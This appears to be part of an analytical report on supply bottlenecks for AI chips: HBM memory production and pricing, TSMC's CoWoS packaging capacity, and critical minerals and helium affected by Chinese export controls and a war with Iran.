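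Moving data also uses more energy than calculating with it. Reading one bit from HBM takes roughly 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so reading a byte takes about 32. An H100 drawing 700 W at its peak 8-bit speed uses 0.35 picojoules per operation. Fetching one 8-bit number from HBM therefore takes about as much energy as 90 operations.

An HBM3E stack sits beside the logic die and has over a thousand data wires, whereas an ordinary server memory module sits centimetres away and has 64. HBM4 doubles the HBM3E count to 2,048. Nvidia wants each HBM4 wire to carry about 11 gigabits a second, which gives 2,048 × 11 ÷ 8 ≈ 2,800 GB/s per stack, over forty times the speed of a fast server module. The stacks can use only two edges of the logic die, because the other two carry links to other chips, so memory makers add capacity by making the stacks taller.

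### Building a stack

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of dies of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. Vertical connections through the dies carry power and data to those above. To make these connections, etching machines cut narrow holes into the wafer, and other tools fill them with metal. The maker adds solder bumps, fixes the wafer to a carrier and grinds down the back of the wafer until the metal shows. It then cuts the wafer into dies and stacks eight or twelve of them on a base die, which manages data traffic to the accelerator.

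The memory stack has to be level with the logic die beside it. Under the older height limit of 720 micrometres, each die in a stack of thirteen had about 55 micrometres, including the gap next to it. Dies this thin warp and crack easily. The industry has since relaxed the limit to 775 micrometres, the thickness of a standard wafer. A taller stack would need thicker logic wafers, which today's tools cannot handle.

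Samsung and Micron stack memory dies by pressing and heating each layer in turn. SK Hynix melts all the solder at once and then moulds the stack once, which is faster. If each joint succeeds independently with probability *p*, a stack with *n* joints works with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per joint, 92% of eight-die stacks work, 89% of twelve-die stacks and 85% of sixteen-die stacks. At 98% per joint, the sixteen-die figure drops to 72%. Actual yields fall faster because small misalignments, harmless alone, add up over many layers.

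Few companies make the bonding machines. SK Hynix bought all its machines from one Korean firm, Hanmi, until late 2024, when it also ordered some from a rival. In April 2025 Hanmi withdrew its service engineers in protest. Patel and colleagues thought that without them, SK Hynix would within months have been unable to ship its main products. Hanmi sent the engineers back in return for a small new order.

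### Three wafers for one

SK Hynix's ordinary DDR4 memory stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, and its HBM3 stores 0.16, largely because the vertical connections take up space. HBM therefore needs about 1.85 times as much silicon per bit before any yield losses. For it to need three times as much, the usual estimate, its yield would also have to be only about 60% of conventional memory's. This is plausible because Patel and colleagues put HBM yields at all three makers well below those of conventional memory.

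A Micron executive quoted by S&P Global (2026) said the ratio was above three and increases with each generation. Chiam and colleagues expected it to be nearly four for HBM4 and higher for its successor, HBM4E. In October 2026, Samsung's head of memory sales, Jaejoong Kim, attributed the increase partly to newer dies being larger and having more metal layers, according to CNews's *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026).

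Accelerators also carry more memory each year. Nvidia increased capacity from 80 GB on the H100 to 288 GB on the B300, and planned about 1,000 GB for Rubin Ultra. Developers tend to use each increase for larger models and longer caches, so memory soon runs short again.

Chiam and colleagues' forecasts for 2026 imply that HBM would make up about 9% of all DRAM bits. Because HBM uses three to four times as much silicon per bit as other DRAM, that 9% would use about a quarter of DRAM wafers. Each extra bit of HBM displaces three or four bits of other DRAM.

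### Phones and laptops

Memory prices rose sharply as a result. Worldwide DRAM revenue reached almost $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier, although bit shipments rose only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, the current standard for PCs and servers, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. A laptop with 16 GB of memory needs eight of these chips, so their total cost rose from about $70 to $384.

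Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20%. Apple raised iPhone and MacBook prices, and other laptop makers raised theirs too. In June 2026, US trade groups for carmakers, medical device makers, telecoms firms and retailers asked the Trump administration to deal with the memory shortage. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* reports a projection that data centres would use about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026.

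Falling phone sales free some memory capacity for HBM. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25% cut in consumer shipments would release ordinary memory bits equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. The same wafers would yield only a quarter to a third as many bits of HBM, or 20–26% of HBM demand.

AI companies also pay the higher memory prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory and flash storage will rise from 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 to 68% in 2027, while their total capital spending grows by half. Under that forecast, spending on memory and storage would more than double, and spending on everything else would fall by about 9%. A fall in spending on other chips, buildings and power equipment is hard to reconcile with TSMC's expansion plans, so 68% is probably too high unless the cloud companies are paying in advance for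 memory they will receive in later years.

### Why memory makers may prefer ordinary memory

HBM used to be more profitable than ordinary DRAM. But buyers usually fix HBM prices in long contracts, while ordinary DRAM prices adjust quickly. By the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of server DDR5 brought in more revenue than a wafer of HBM, according to a TrendForce estimate reported in The Tribune's *Samsung's HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026).

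If HBM needs *r* times the silicon per bit, it earns as much per wafer as ordinary memory when

$$p_{\text{HBM}} = r \times p_{\text{DRAM}}.$$

DRAM averaged about $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026. With *r* between 3 and 4, HBM would have to sell for $5.70 to $7.60 per gigabit to match DRAM's revenue. Samsung's HBM3E sold for about $1.50, and Korean media reported that it was asking more than $4.50 for HBM4. TrendForce's range for HBM4 in 2027 is $3 to $5.50, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), so even the top of the range is below the price needed. HBM also costs more to process, so the gap in profit is wider than the gap in revenue.

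Memory makers have responded cautiously. *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push* (Chiang, 2026) described Korean reports that SK Hynix was slowing its conversion of lines to HBM4. A few weeks later, *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels* (Wang, 2026) reported that both companies were putting their flexible capacity into ordinary memory while keeping the HBM volumes they had promised. Contracts partly explain why they are still making HBM. They may also expect prices for ordinary memory to fall sooner than prices for HBM.

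Wafers switched from HBM to ordinary memory often still end up in AI servers. Nvidia's Rubin rack has 72 GPUs with 288 GB of HBM each, about 21 TB in all. Its 36 central processors have 1,536 GB of ordinary memory each, about 55 TB in all. That is three times as much per processor as in the previous generation. If HBM takes four times as much silicon per bit, ordinary memory accounts for 40% of the rack's DRAM wafers.

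### How long the shortage might last

Samsung has allocated all of its 2027 HBM4 output and expects shortages to continue into 2028. SK Hynix thinks they could last until 2030. The head of the Taiwanese memory company TeamGroup expects the shortages to be worst between late 2026 and mid-2027, and doesn't expect supply and demand to balance before the second half of 2028, according to Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar*. TrendForce forecasts that prices will rise more slowly during 2027 but will not fall.

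By contrast, the Korean brokerage BNK thinks that demand has already peaked and that prices will drop sharply around mid-2027, according to UNIAN's *Кінець дефіциту* (2026). BNK argues that cloud companies bought memory for data centres that were not ready to open, so recent purchases exceeded real use.

KB Securities, another Korean brokerage, estimated in September that Samsung and SK Hynix held fewer than ten days of stock, according to TechRadar's *The memory chip market is heading toward a severe shortage* (2026). That doesn't refute BNK's forecast, because customers would hold the surplus it describes. Producers that sell memory under long contracts also have reason to predict a long shortage. The memory industry has a history of booms that end in gluts, so BNK's forecast deserves some weight, but most of the evidence points to continued scarcity through at least early 2027.

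### How CoWoS packaging works

Ordinary circuit boards cannot carry thousands of wires between a logic die and its memory, since their wiring is too coarse. TSMC's CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) solves this with an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring beneath the chips. The original version works like this:

1. TSMC makes the interposers on a 300 mm silicon wafer, with metal connections running down through the silicon.
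2. Machines place tested logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on that wafer and solder them down. Resin fills the gaps.
3. TSMC grinds the back of the wafer until the vertical connections show, adds larger solder bumps, and cuts the wafer into separate pieces.
4. Each piece goes onto a substrate, a small board that spreads the connections out far enough for a server board to use. Substrate makers build it from layers of copper and insulating film. Almost all of the film comes from Ajinomoto, a Japanese company better known for seasoning.
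5. Testers run the finished package through its functions and reject any that fail.

Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, a newer version that replaces the single sheet of silicon with small silicon bridges where the wiring must be densest. Epoch AI assumes yields of 95–99% for the original version and somewhat less for CoWoS-L. A failed package usually wastes the logic dies and memory inside it, so early testing is worthwhile.

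Testing has become slower as packages have become more complex. Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as the H100's generation, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. At that upper limit, each tester could check only one-seventh as many chips in a given time.

Larger packages cause another problem, because wafers are round. TSMC now makes packages five times the size of a lithography field, and plans to reach nine and then fourteen times. If the packages are square, simple geometry gives the number that fit on a wafer:

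| Package size | Side of the square | Packages per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 fields | 66 mm | 12 |
| 9 fields | 88 mm | 5 |
| 14 fields | 110 mm | 3 |

Cutting interposers the size of 14 reticle fields from a round wafer wastes half the wafer. TSMC is developing a version of its CoWoS packaging, called CoPoS, that uses rectangular panels instead. Pilot production is due in mid-2027 and volume production in 2028–29.

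### Who uses the parts

Epoch AI has estimated how much of each input the four largest US chip designers consumed. It started from chip sales and moved each quarter's figures back by eight to ten weeks, to when the factories used the parts. It added unsold chips, multiplied by an estimated parts list for each model, and allowed for failures. It then divided the result by an estimate of world supply, using TSMC's revenue to estimate wafer supply, memory makers' statements for HBM, and analysts' capacity figures for packaging.

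| Designer | Advanced wafers, 2025 | Packaging, 2025 | HBM by value, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 7% | 59% | 69% |
| Google | – | 13% | 8% |
| AMD | – | 9% | 7% |
| Amazon | – | 7% | 6% |
| All four | 10% | 87% | 90% |

(Google, AMD and Amazon together used about 3% of advanced wafers. Amazon's packaging figure is what remains after subtracting the others from the total.)

The four designers took 98–99% of packaging capacity in late 2024 and early 2025, but their share fell to around 85% as TSMC added capacity. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) concludes that the main bottleneck moved from packaging to memory during 2025. By Epoch AI's figures, HBM rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging fell from 19%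 to 15%.

Sold-out order books and rising prices are better evidence of an HBM shortage than AI's high share of HBM use. AI accelerators are almost the only use for HBM, so their share would be close to 100% even in a glut. AI's shares of wafers and HBM do show how much an AI company could gain by outbidding other industries, which was a lot for wafers and very little for HBM.

Epoch AI has to infer most of its inputs. Companies don't report chip sales by model, TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, and nobody outside Nvidia knows how much HBM it has in stock. In about 5% of the model's simulations for 2025, the four designers used more HBM than the world produced. An earlier Epoch AI analysis of the same year, which assumed a longer delay between wafer and sale, estimated 12% for wafers and over 90% for packaging.

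Some outside checks support the model. Its estimate that Nvidia used 187,000 packaging wafers in 2024 is close to JP Morgan's 192,000. The gap is larger for Google in 2025, with the model's 81,000 against JP Morgan's 96,000, perhaps because JP Morgan counts other chips that Broadcom helps to make. Epoch AI also divided Nvidia's $1.9 billion write-down on H20 chips, which US export rules had blocked, by its own estimate of what each chip cost to make. The result was 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matched independent reports. These errors are too small to change the contrast between wafers and the other two inputs, though a single quarter's figure could easily be wrong by several percentage points.

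### How much CoWoS capacity TSMC has

Every figure for CoWoS capacity is an outsider's estimate. Epoch AI uses year-end numbers from SemiWiki, TrendForce and DIGITIMES. 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) reports what equipment makers told DIGITIMES, and TechNews's *對手看不到車尾燈* (2026) cites a forecast by Mizuho Securities. Zeng (2026) of the research firm IDC reported a target in March. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) quotes the China Times.

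| Year | Wafers a month | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | SemiWiki, used by Epoch AI |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | SemiWiki, used by Epoch AI |
| 2024 | Just over 30,000 | Equipment makers |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | SemiWiki and TrendForce, used by Epoch AI |
| 2025 | 70,000 | Equipment makers |
| 2026 | 88,000 | DIGITIMES, in June 2025 |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | SemiWiki and DIGITIMES, used by Epoch AI |
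| 2026 | 125,000 | IDC, in March 2026 |
| 2026 | 140,000, raised from 120,000 | Mizuho, in July 2026 |
| 2026 | Over 130,000 | Equipment makers in July, China Times in October |
| 2026 | Over 106,000 | Industry estimates cited by TrendForce, in October 2026 |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 | Equipment makers, China Times |
| 2027 | 227,000 | Industry estimates cited by TrendForce |
| 2027 | 240,000–260,000 | Optimists in the market, for the end of the year |

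Estimates for 2026 range from 88,000 to 140,000. Much of that spread arose because forecasters kept raising their numbers as TSMC expanded. The October figure of 106,000 may seem an exception because it is an average for the year. Growth from 70,000 at the end of 2025 to about 135,000 at the end of 2026 would average 102,500.

TSMC has given only a growth rate for capacity, more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. At 80% a year, capacity would grow about 19-fold over the five years, so 200,000 in 2027 would imply a little over 10,000 in 2022, which fits the 2023 figure.

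### Is packaging still a bottleneck?

In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues called TSMC's CoWoS packaging "tight but easing". They argued that TSMC had little reason to build more packaging lines than its N3 wafers could fill, and that other companies could take some of the work. That month, Zeng still described advanced packaging as in short supply. In June, investors quoted in TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) expected the gap to halve by the end of the year.

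Later reports were more pessimistic. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, wrote in July that supply was still tight and that new packaging tools took at least seven to nine months to arrive. In October, Tom's Hardware put lead times at up to eight months, up from three to six, and reported that TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by as much as 20%. Trade reports also described a shortage of Ajinomoto's film. Larger substrates with more layers need more of it. By November TSMC's lines were full, according to DIGITIMES research in 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*.

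Part of the explanation is that demand grew after March. By July, TSMC's expected equipment needs had reached 1.9 times its original estimate. Makers of server processors also began to compete for the same lines. A shortage can also ease while the lines stay full, because customers still have to wait if the gap between supply and demand shrinks from 20% to 10%.

Chiam and colleagues compared packaging with wafers to see which would run out first, while the other side measured how busy packaging was. Full lines and long waits for tools show that packaging has no spare capacity, but not that it is the binding constraint. Data on stocks of finished logic dies would settle this, but none of these reports gives them. Packaging is limiting output if dies are piling up in front of the packaging lines, but not if the lines sometimes wait for dies or HBM. N3 wafers and HBM were both short in late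 2026, and packaging was probably nearly as tight a constraint.

DIGITIMES expects TSMC's customers to need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers in 2027, or about 180,000 a month. TSMC would match that demand over the year if its capacity grew steadily from 135,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 225,000 at the end of 2027. Reaching only 200,000 would leave it about 7% short, and reaching 250,000 would give it about 7% to spare. In October, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, promised sufficient capacity, Focus Taiwan reported. On these figures, TSMC has a fair chance of keeping that promise, though slow testing or a shortage of film could still delay packages that have a place on the line.

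### Where relief could come from

Intel offers the main alternative to CoWoS. Its EMIB technology embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate, so it needs no interposer and avoids the waste of cutting large squares from a round wafer. DIGITIMES expects Amazon to use it for some Trainium3 chips in the first half of 2027, and Google for its TPU v9 in the first half of 2028. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in July 2026 that EMIB-T, the version Google plans to use, was meeting its yield targets. At TSMC's October earnings call, an analyst asked whether the company would help customers whose Intel supply fell short. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said it would, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*, though TSMC could do little on short notice because its own lines were full.

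Outside packaging firms can take simpler work. The two largest, ASE and Amkor, will package some of AMD's and Nvidia's server processors, which leaves more of TSMC's lines for accelerators. DIGITIMES expects ASE to reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027 and Amkor 20,000. It forecasts demand for their CoWoS-like packaging at 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times the 2026 level, which implies about 7,000 a month in 2026. TrendForce's June report forecast that these firms and their peers would add 50,000 to 60,000 a month in 2026. That forecast looks about a year too early, unless it includes other kinds of packaging.

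GlobalFoundries will make interposers for TSMC in the United States under a five-year, $2 billion contract, with output rising from the first half of 2028. The extra supply would help only if interposers were the scarce part.

CSIS estimates that a new memory fab costs $15–20 billion and takes several years to build. Micron planned to begin building an HBM plant in Hiroshima in May 2026 and to ship from it in 2028, according to The Business Engineer. TrendForce also expects little growth in DRAM supply before 2028. More money can't bring a fab planned for 2028 into production a year earlier, though some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its EUV machines.

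The quickest way to make more HBM is to convert an existing DRAM line. This mostly means adding the tools that make the vertical connections and solder bumps, and requires no new fab. Each HBM bit gained displaces three or four bits of ordinary memory, which currently earns more per wafer. Much of the HBM supply in 2027 will therefore depend on HBM prices. TrendForce expects them to rise 121% on average, which would narrow the gap in revenue per wafer but, at late-2026 prices, not close it.

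## Rare earths, gallium, helium and other materials

Chipmaking also depends on dozens of minerals and gases, and most of the world's supply of several of them comes from a single country or town. Rare earths are not especially rare, and chips contain very little of them, though they get the most attention.

The rare earths are seventeen metallic elements. They are relatively abundant in the Earth's crust, but deposits rich enough to mine are less common, according to *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026), a chapter of the US Geological Survey's yearly mineral summaries. In 2025 cerium oxide cost $1.71 a kilogram and neodymium oxide $73. The "heavy" rare earths are scarcer, and *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026) lists terbium oxide at $1,010 a kilogram.

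The biggest use of rare earths worldwide is in magnets. Neodymium, iron and boron make the strongest permanent magnets in mass production, and a little dysprosium or terbium helps them stay strong when hot. These magnets drive the fast-moving stages in lithography machines, the arms in disk drives, and many fans and pumps. Gallium and germanium, which news reports often group with the rare earths, are different metals that do go into some chips.

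The supply figures in the table are mostly USGS estimates for 2025. The 85% figure for China's share of rare earth processing capacity comes from Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar* (2025), and the quartz figure comes from Energy Connects' *China Announces Quartz Discovery Vital to Chips to Rival US Mine* (2025).

| Material | Where it enters the chain | Main suppliers |
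|---|---|---|
| Neodymium | Magnets in chipmaking machines, disk drives, wind turbines and cooling equipment | China mines about 69% of all rare earths and has 85% of processing capacity |
| Dysprosium, terbium | Added to the same magnets to resist heat | China |
| Yttrium | Protective coatings inside etching machines, some lasers | China processes nearly all of it |
| Gallium | Power-conversion chips, lasers for optical links | China, 99% |
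| Germanium | Optical fibre, some transistors | China leads, exact share unknown |
| Tungsten | Contacts between transistors and wiring | China mines 79% |
| Helium | Cools wafers, finds leaks, fills large disk drives | United States 43%, Qatar 33% |
| Neon | Laser gas in DUV lithography machines | Air-separation plants in many countries |
| High-purity quartz | Crucibles in which makers melt silicon for wafers | Two mines near Spruce Pine, North Carolina, over 80% |
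| Copper | Wiring in chips, power cables, transformers | Chile leads in mining, China in refining |

### Ore, mining and refining

China's share of the world total rises from ore reserves to mining to the production of usable metal. A country can have ore without mining it, or mine ore without being able to turn it into metal.

| Material | China's share of known reserves | Share of mining | Share of refining |
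|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 4% | 8% | 48% |
| Rare earths | About half | 69% | 85% |
| Gallium | – | No separate mines | 99% |

Copper is the clearest case of China refining far more than it mines. China mined 1.8 million tonnes in 2025 and refined 14 million, mostly from other countries' ore and partly from scrap (Flanagan, 2026, *Copper*). Tungsten is an exception because its mines are mostly Chinese.

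Rare earths are difficult to separate. They occur mixed together and are chemically so alike that a refinery passes them through hundreds of tanks, each of which separates them only slightly. The United States mined 51,000 tonnes in 2025 but produced only 8,900 tonnes of compounds and metals. It exported or stockpiled most of the rest. Brazil has 21 million tonnes of reserves, about a quarter of the world's, but mined 2,000 tonnes.

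Gallium is a by-product, mainly of turning bauxite into alumina for aluminium. Bauxite contains about 50 parts per million of gallium, and the world's bauxite holds over a million tonnes (Schnebele 2026, *Gallium*). That is more than a thousand years of output at the 2025 rate, though nobody could recover all of it. China dominates production because its alumina refineries installed the equipment to recover gallium. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped primary production between 2013 and 2016.

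### How much AI hardware uses

Gallium nitride is a thin film on a power chip, so the quantity is easy to estimate. Suppose that the world makes 20 million accelerators a year and that the power supplies for each one contain 10 square centimetres of gallium nitride, 5 micrometres thick. Both figures are guesses, and the area is probably generous. Gallium nitride weighs 6.15 grams per cubic centimetre and is 83% gallium, so each accelerator needs

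$$10\ \text{cm}^2 \times 0.0005\ \text{cm} \times 6.15\ \text{g/cm}^3 \times 0.83 \approx 0.026\ \text{g}.$$

Twenty million accelerators need about half a tonne of gallium. Even if factories wasted 90% of it, they would use 5 tonnes, or 0.6% of the 900 tonnes that the world produced in 2025. At the average US import price of $580 a kilogram, the 5 tonnes would cost about $3 million.

The figures for the whole US economy lead to a similar conclusion. US companies reported using 19 tonnes of gallium in 2025, and the country imported another 110 tonnes of gallium arsenide wafers, which are about half gallium by weight. The gallium in those wafers plus the 25 tonnes of imported metal comes to about 78 tonnes, or 9% of world output. Plants outside China could make up to 120 tonnes a year but made only 9. In principle they could supply the whole country, but some of that capacity has stood idle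 for a decade and some is in Ukraine.

Copper is different because AI uses far more of it. At 50 tonnes per megawatt of data centre, which is a high estimate, the 20 GW that Patel expected the United States to add in 2026 would need a million tonnes, or about 3% of the world's refined output of 29 million tonnes. Adding 200 GW a year, his ceiling, would need 10 million tonnes, about a third of current output, not counting new power stations and grid lines. Mines cannot expand that fast, so data centres would have to take copper from other buyers.

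AI companies could afford to outbid other copper buyers. At the 2025 London price of about $9,700 a tonne, the copper for a gigawatt would cost less than $500 million, under 1% of the $50 billion that Patel gives as the total cost of a gigawatt. Aluminium can also replace copper in power cables and much electrical equipment. MetalRadar (2026), using International Copper Study Group figures, reported that the refined copper market was still in surplus by 98,000 tonnes in the first half of 2026.

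### China's export controls

China has restricted mineral exports repeatedly since 2023, largely in response to US controls on chips and chipmaking machines.

| Date | Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Exporters need licences for gallium and germanium | In force |
| December 2024 | No sales of gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials to the United States | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
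| December 2024 | No dual-use goods for US military users | In force |
| February 2025 | Controls on some tungsten products | No suspension announced |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, and for magnets containing them | In force, with general licences for some exporters |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, and foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | On hold until 10 January 2027 |

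China's broadest rare earth export rule, from October 2025, would have required companies outside China to get Beijing's permission to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). It would also have covered goods made with Chinese rare earth technology, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025).

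Trump and Xi met in Busan at the end of October 2025, and the following month China suspended for a year both the October rule and the ban on sales to the United States. It still required licences for gallium, germanium and the seven rare earths. Rare earth exports had already risen 75% between September and October.

China makes nearly all of the world's gallium, so its ban on sales to the US was a good test of its power over the supply. The ban did not reduce US imports of gallium metal, which more than doubled in 2025, from 11 to 25 tonnes, while reported use stayed at about 19 tonnes. The average import price rose by about 30%. Some companies had run short and rerouted shipments through third countries, according to Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025). The biggest source of US imports between 2021 and 2024 was Canada, which has no primary production,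 so much of that metal had probably come from China.

Germanium was harder to replace. China's worldwide exports of germanium metal fell from 36.7 tonnes in the first nine months of 2023 to 7.5 tonnes in the same months of 2025 (Tolcin, 2026, *Germanium*). The average price rose from $1,392 to $4,100 a kilogram over those two years. US imports of the metal fell by two-thirds in 2025, but imports of germanium dioxide, which fibre makers use, rose by half. Total US imports, measured by germanium content, fell by about a quarter.

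Tungsten prices in Rotterdam also doubled during 2025 (Saloum, *Tungsten*, 2026). Buyers could not rely on Chinese exports recovering. China had been a net exporter a year earlier, but in the first two months of 2026 it imported 1,363 tonnes more tungsten than it exported, according to SMM's *China's Tungsten Exports Fall in January-February 2026, While Ore Imports Skyrocket* (2026). A new mine in Kazakhstan produced 2,400 tonnes in 2025, compared with 67,000 tonnes in China.

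The truce did not end the yttrium shortage. In February 2026, Chinese shipments to US companies were still low and some aerospace and semiconductor firms were running short, according to Reuters reporting cited in Stratfor's *Chinese Export Controls Still Causing Yttrium, Scandium Shortages* (2026). Yttrium oxide cost only $9 a kilogram at Chinese ports in 2025, according to Johnston's *Yttrium* (2026), but the low price is little help to buyers whose suppliers can't get an export licence.

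China extended the suspensions for two months when they were about to lapse in November 2026. On 9 November it extended the pause on the October rule, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November it extended the pause on its ban on mineral sales to the US, days after Washington had tightened its rules on Chinese use of AI chips in overseas data centres and China had threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), pointed out that China had only extended a pause and had kept its system of controls. The extensions end around the same time as the tariff truce, which is due to expire on 10 January.

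### The cut-off of Japan

Japan fared much worse than the United States. In November 2025 its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japan might become involved in a war over Taiwan. China responded in January 2026 with a broad ban on dual-use exports to Japan and stopped reviewing rare earth licence applications, according to Mint's *China deprives Japan of rare-earths supply, escalating dispute*. The restrictions applied across Japanese industry, not just to defence firms.

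Chinese exports of dysprosium, terbium and gallium to Japan had almost stopped by May, according to Chinese customs data that Soha's *Trung Quốc 'siết van' với Nhật Bản* (2026) relayed from Reuters. Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026) cites Japanese government statistics showing that Japan imported 13 tonnes of dysprosium raw materials in the first half of the year, 82% less than a year earlier, and 204 tonnes of yttrium, 74% less. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and has reason to stress Japan's dependence, but the customs data from both countries agree.

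A Japanese chip equipment maker told Nikkei that it had been unable to import any rare earth magnets from China since November. A customer of Shin-Etsu, a large magnet maker, said the company had stopped taking new orders for magnets containing dysprosium. The car-parts maker Aisin admitted that the controls had affected its production. By July, company filings showed that the shortage of critical minerals was starting to affect the wider economy, according to *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed* (Sugiyama and Suzuki, 2026).

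The only one of these cases with an acknowledged effect on output involves a car-parts maker. Chipmaking could still be affected, because Japanese firms supply many of the world's etching and cleaning machines. A machine maker that ran out of magnets would deliver late, which would reduce chip output only a year or more afterwards.

### Helium and the war with Iran

Natural gas is the only source of useful amounts of helium. Chip factories use helium to cool wafers, carry reactive gases and test vacuum chambers for leaks. Qatar produced 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres in 2025 (Goodin, 2026, *Helium and Rare Gases*).

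Iranian strikes on the Ras Laffan gas complex, just after the war began, halted Qatari production in early March 2026. The Strait of Hormuz was effectively closed to Western commercial shipping. Helium prices rose by 40–100% within weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. *A Helium Shortage Is About to Hit the Chip Industry* (Small, 2026) reported that about 200 special helium containers were stranded in the strait.

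The countries that make most advanced chips were badly exposed. South Korea bought nearly 65% of its helium from Qatar in 2025. Taiwan got nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from there, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). Even so, SK Hynix said it had enough stock, and TSMC expected no significant short-term effect, according to *Drone strikes halt a third of the world's helium supply* (Jacobs).

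By July 2026 the United States had become the main source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, even though China had also banned exports for a time (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). About 30% of world supply was still missing in November (Marketplace, 2026, *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*). Yet TSMC's N3 revenue rose by more than half between late 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, and DRAM shipments grew slightly. Those figures are consistent with a small loss of output, but not a large one.

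Chipmakers kept going because they could outbid other users. In the United States, semiconductors, fibre optics and controlled atmospheres together account for 17% of helium use, the same share as lifting gas for balloons and airships. If chips use a quarter of the world's helium, a larger share because most factories are in Asia, everyone else would have to cut their use by about 40% to leave chipmakers' supply untouched. Such a cut would be hard on hospitals, whose MRI scanners need liquid helium. Chipmakers can easily afford higher prices, since all the helium that US producers sold in 2025 was worth $970 million, less than a tenth of one quarter's N3 revenue.

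Qatar's production could recover faster than the size of the shortage suggests. QatarEnergy announced that the damage would cut its yearly helium exports by 14%, or about 5% of world supply. The closed strait accounts for most of the rest of the shortage. But some analysts expect Qatar to need about five years to regain the lost capacity. Asian chipmakers have meanwhile replaced their dependence on Qatar with dependence on the US, a risk Wang (2026) raises in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*.

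### Could minerals stop AI from scaling?

The argument that they could has five premises:

1. Nobody can make AI hardware without certain minerals and gases.
2. One country or one site supplies most of each.
3. Politics, war or accident could stop that supply.
4. Buyers could not replace it before their stocks ran out.
5. The shortage would fall on AI and not on other users.

AI hardware needs these materials even when the quantities are small, since a lithography machine that lacks a few magnets can't ship. How soon a cut-off would matter depends on the material. Magnets sit in machines that run for a decade or more, so losing the supply would mainly delay new machines. If ASML had no magnets for a year, the existing EUV machines would keep printing, but the fleet would not grow by the 25% or so that ASML's plans imply. Factories use up helium, tungsten and quartz crucibles, so they need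 a steady supply. The same is true to some extent of yttrium, because yttrium coatings wear away.

Supply of most of these materials is also concentrated, but not always in China's favour. Chinese wafer makers, too, need quartz from Spruce Pine, North Carolina. China announced new deposits in April 2025, but early tests reached a purity of 99.995–99.998%, compared with over 99.999% for Spruce Pine's quartz, according to Goodin (2026), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*. *When the Chips Are Down*, an analysis by the consultancy BRG, argues that China's leverage is "real but bounded", because China still depends on foreign tools, software and expertise. It adds that each restriction shows the target what to stockpile. That is plausible, though Japan had been trying to reduce its dependence since a similar dispute in 2010 and was still unprepared in 2026.

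Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut neon and helium supplies in 2022, and Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine in 2024, stopping quartz production there. Stocks were large enough to prevent an acute quartz shortage, according to CRU, a commodities consultancy, and both producers resumed sooner than feared.

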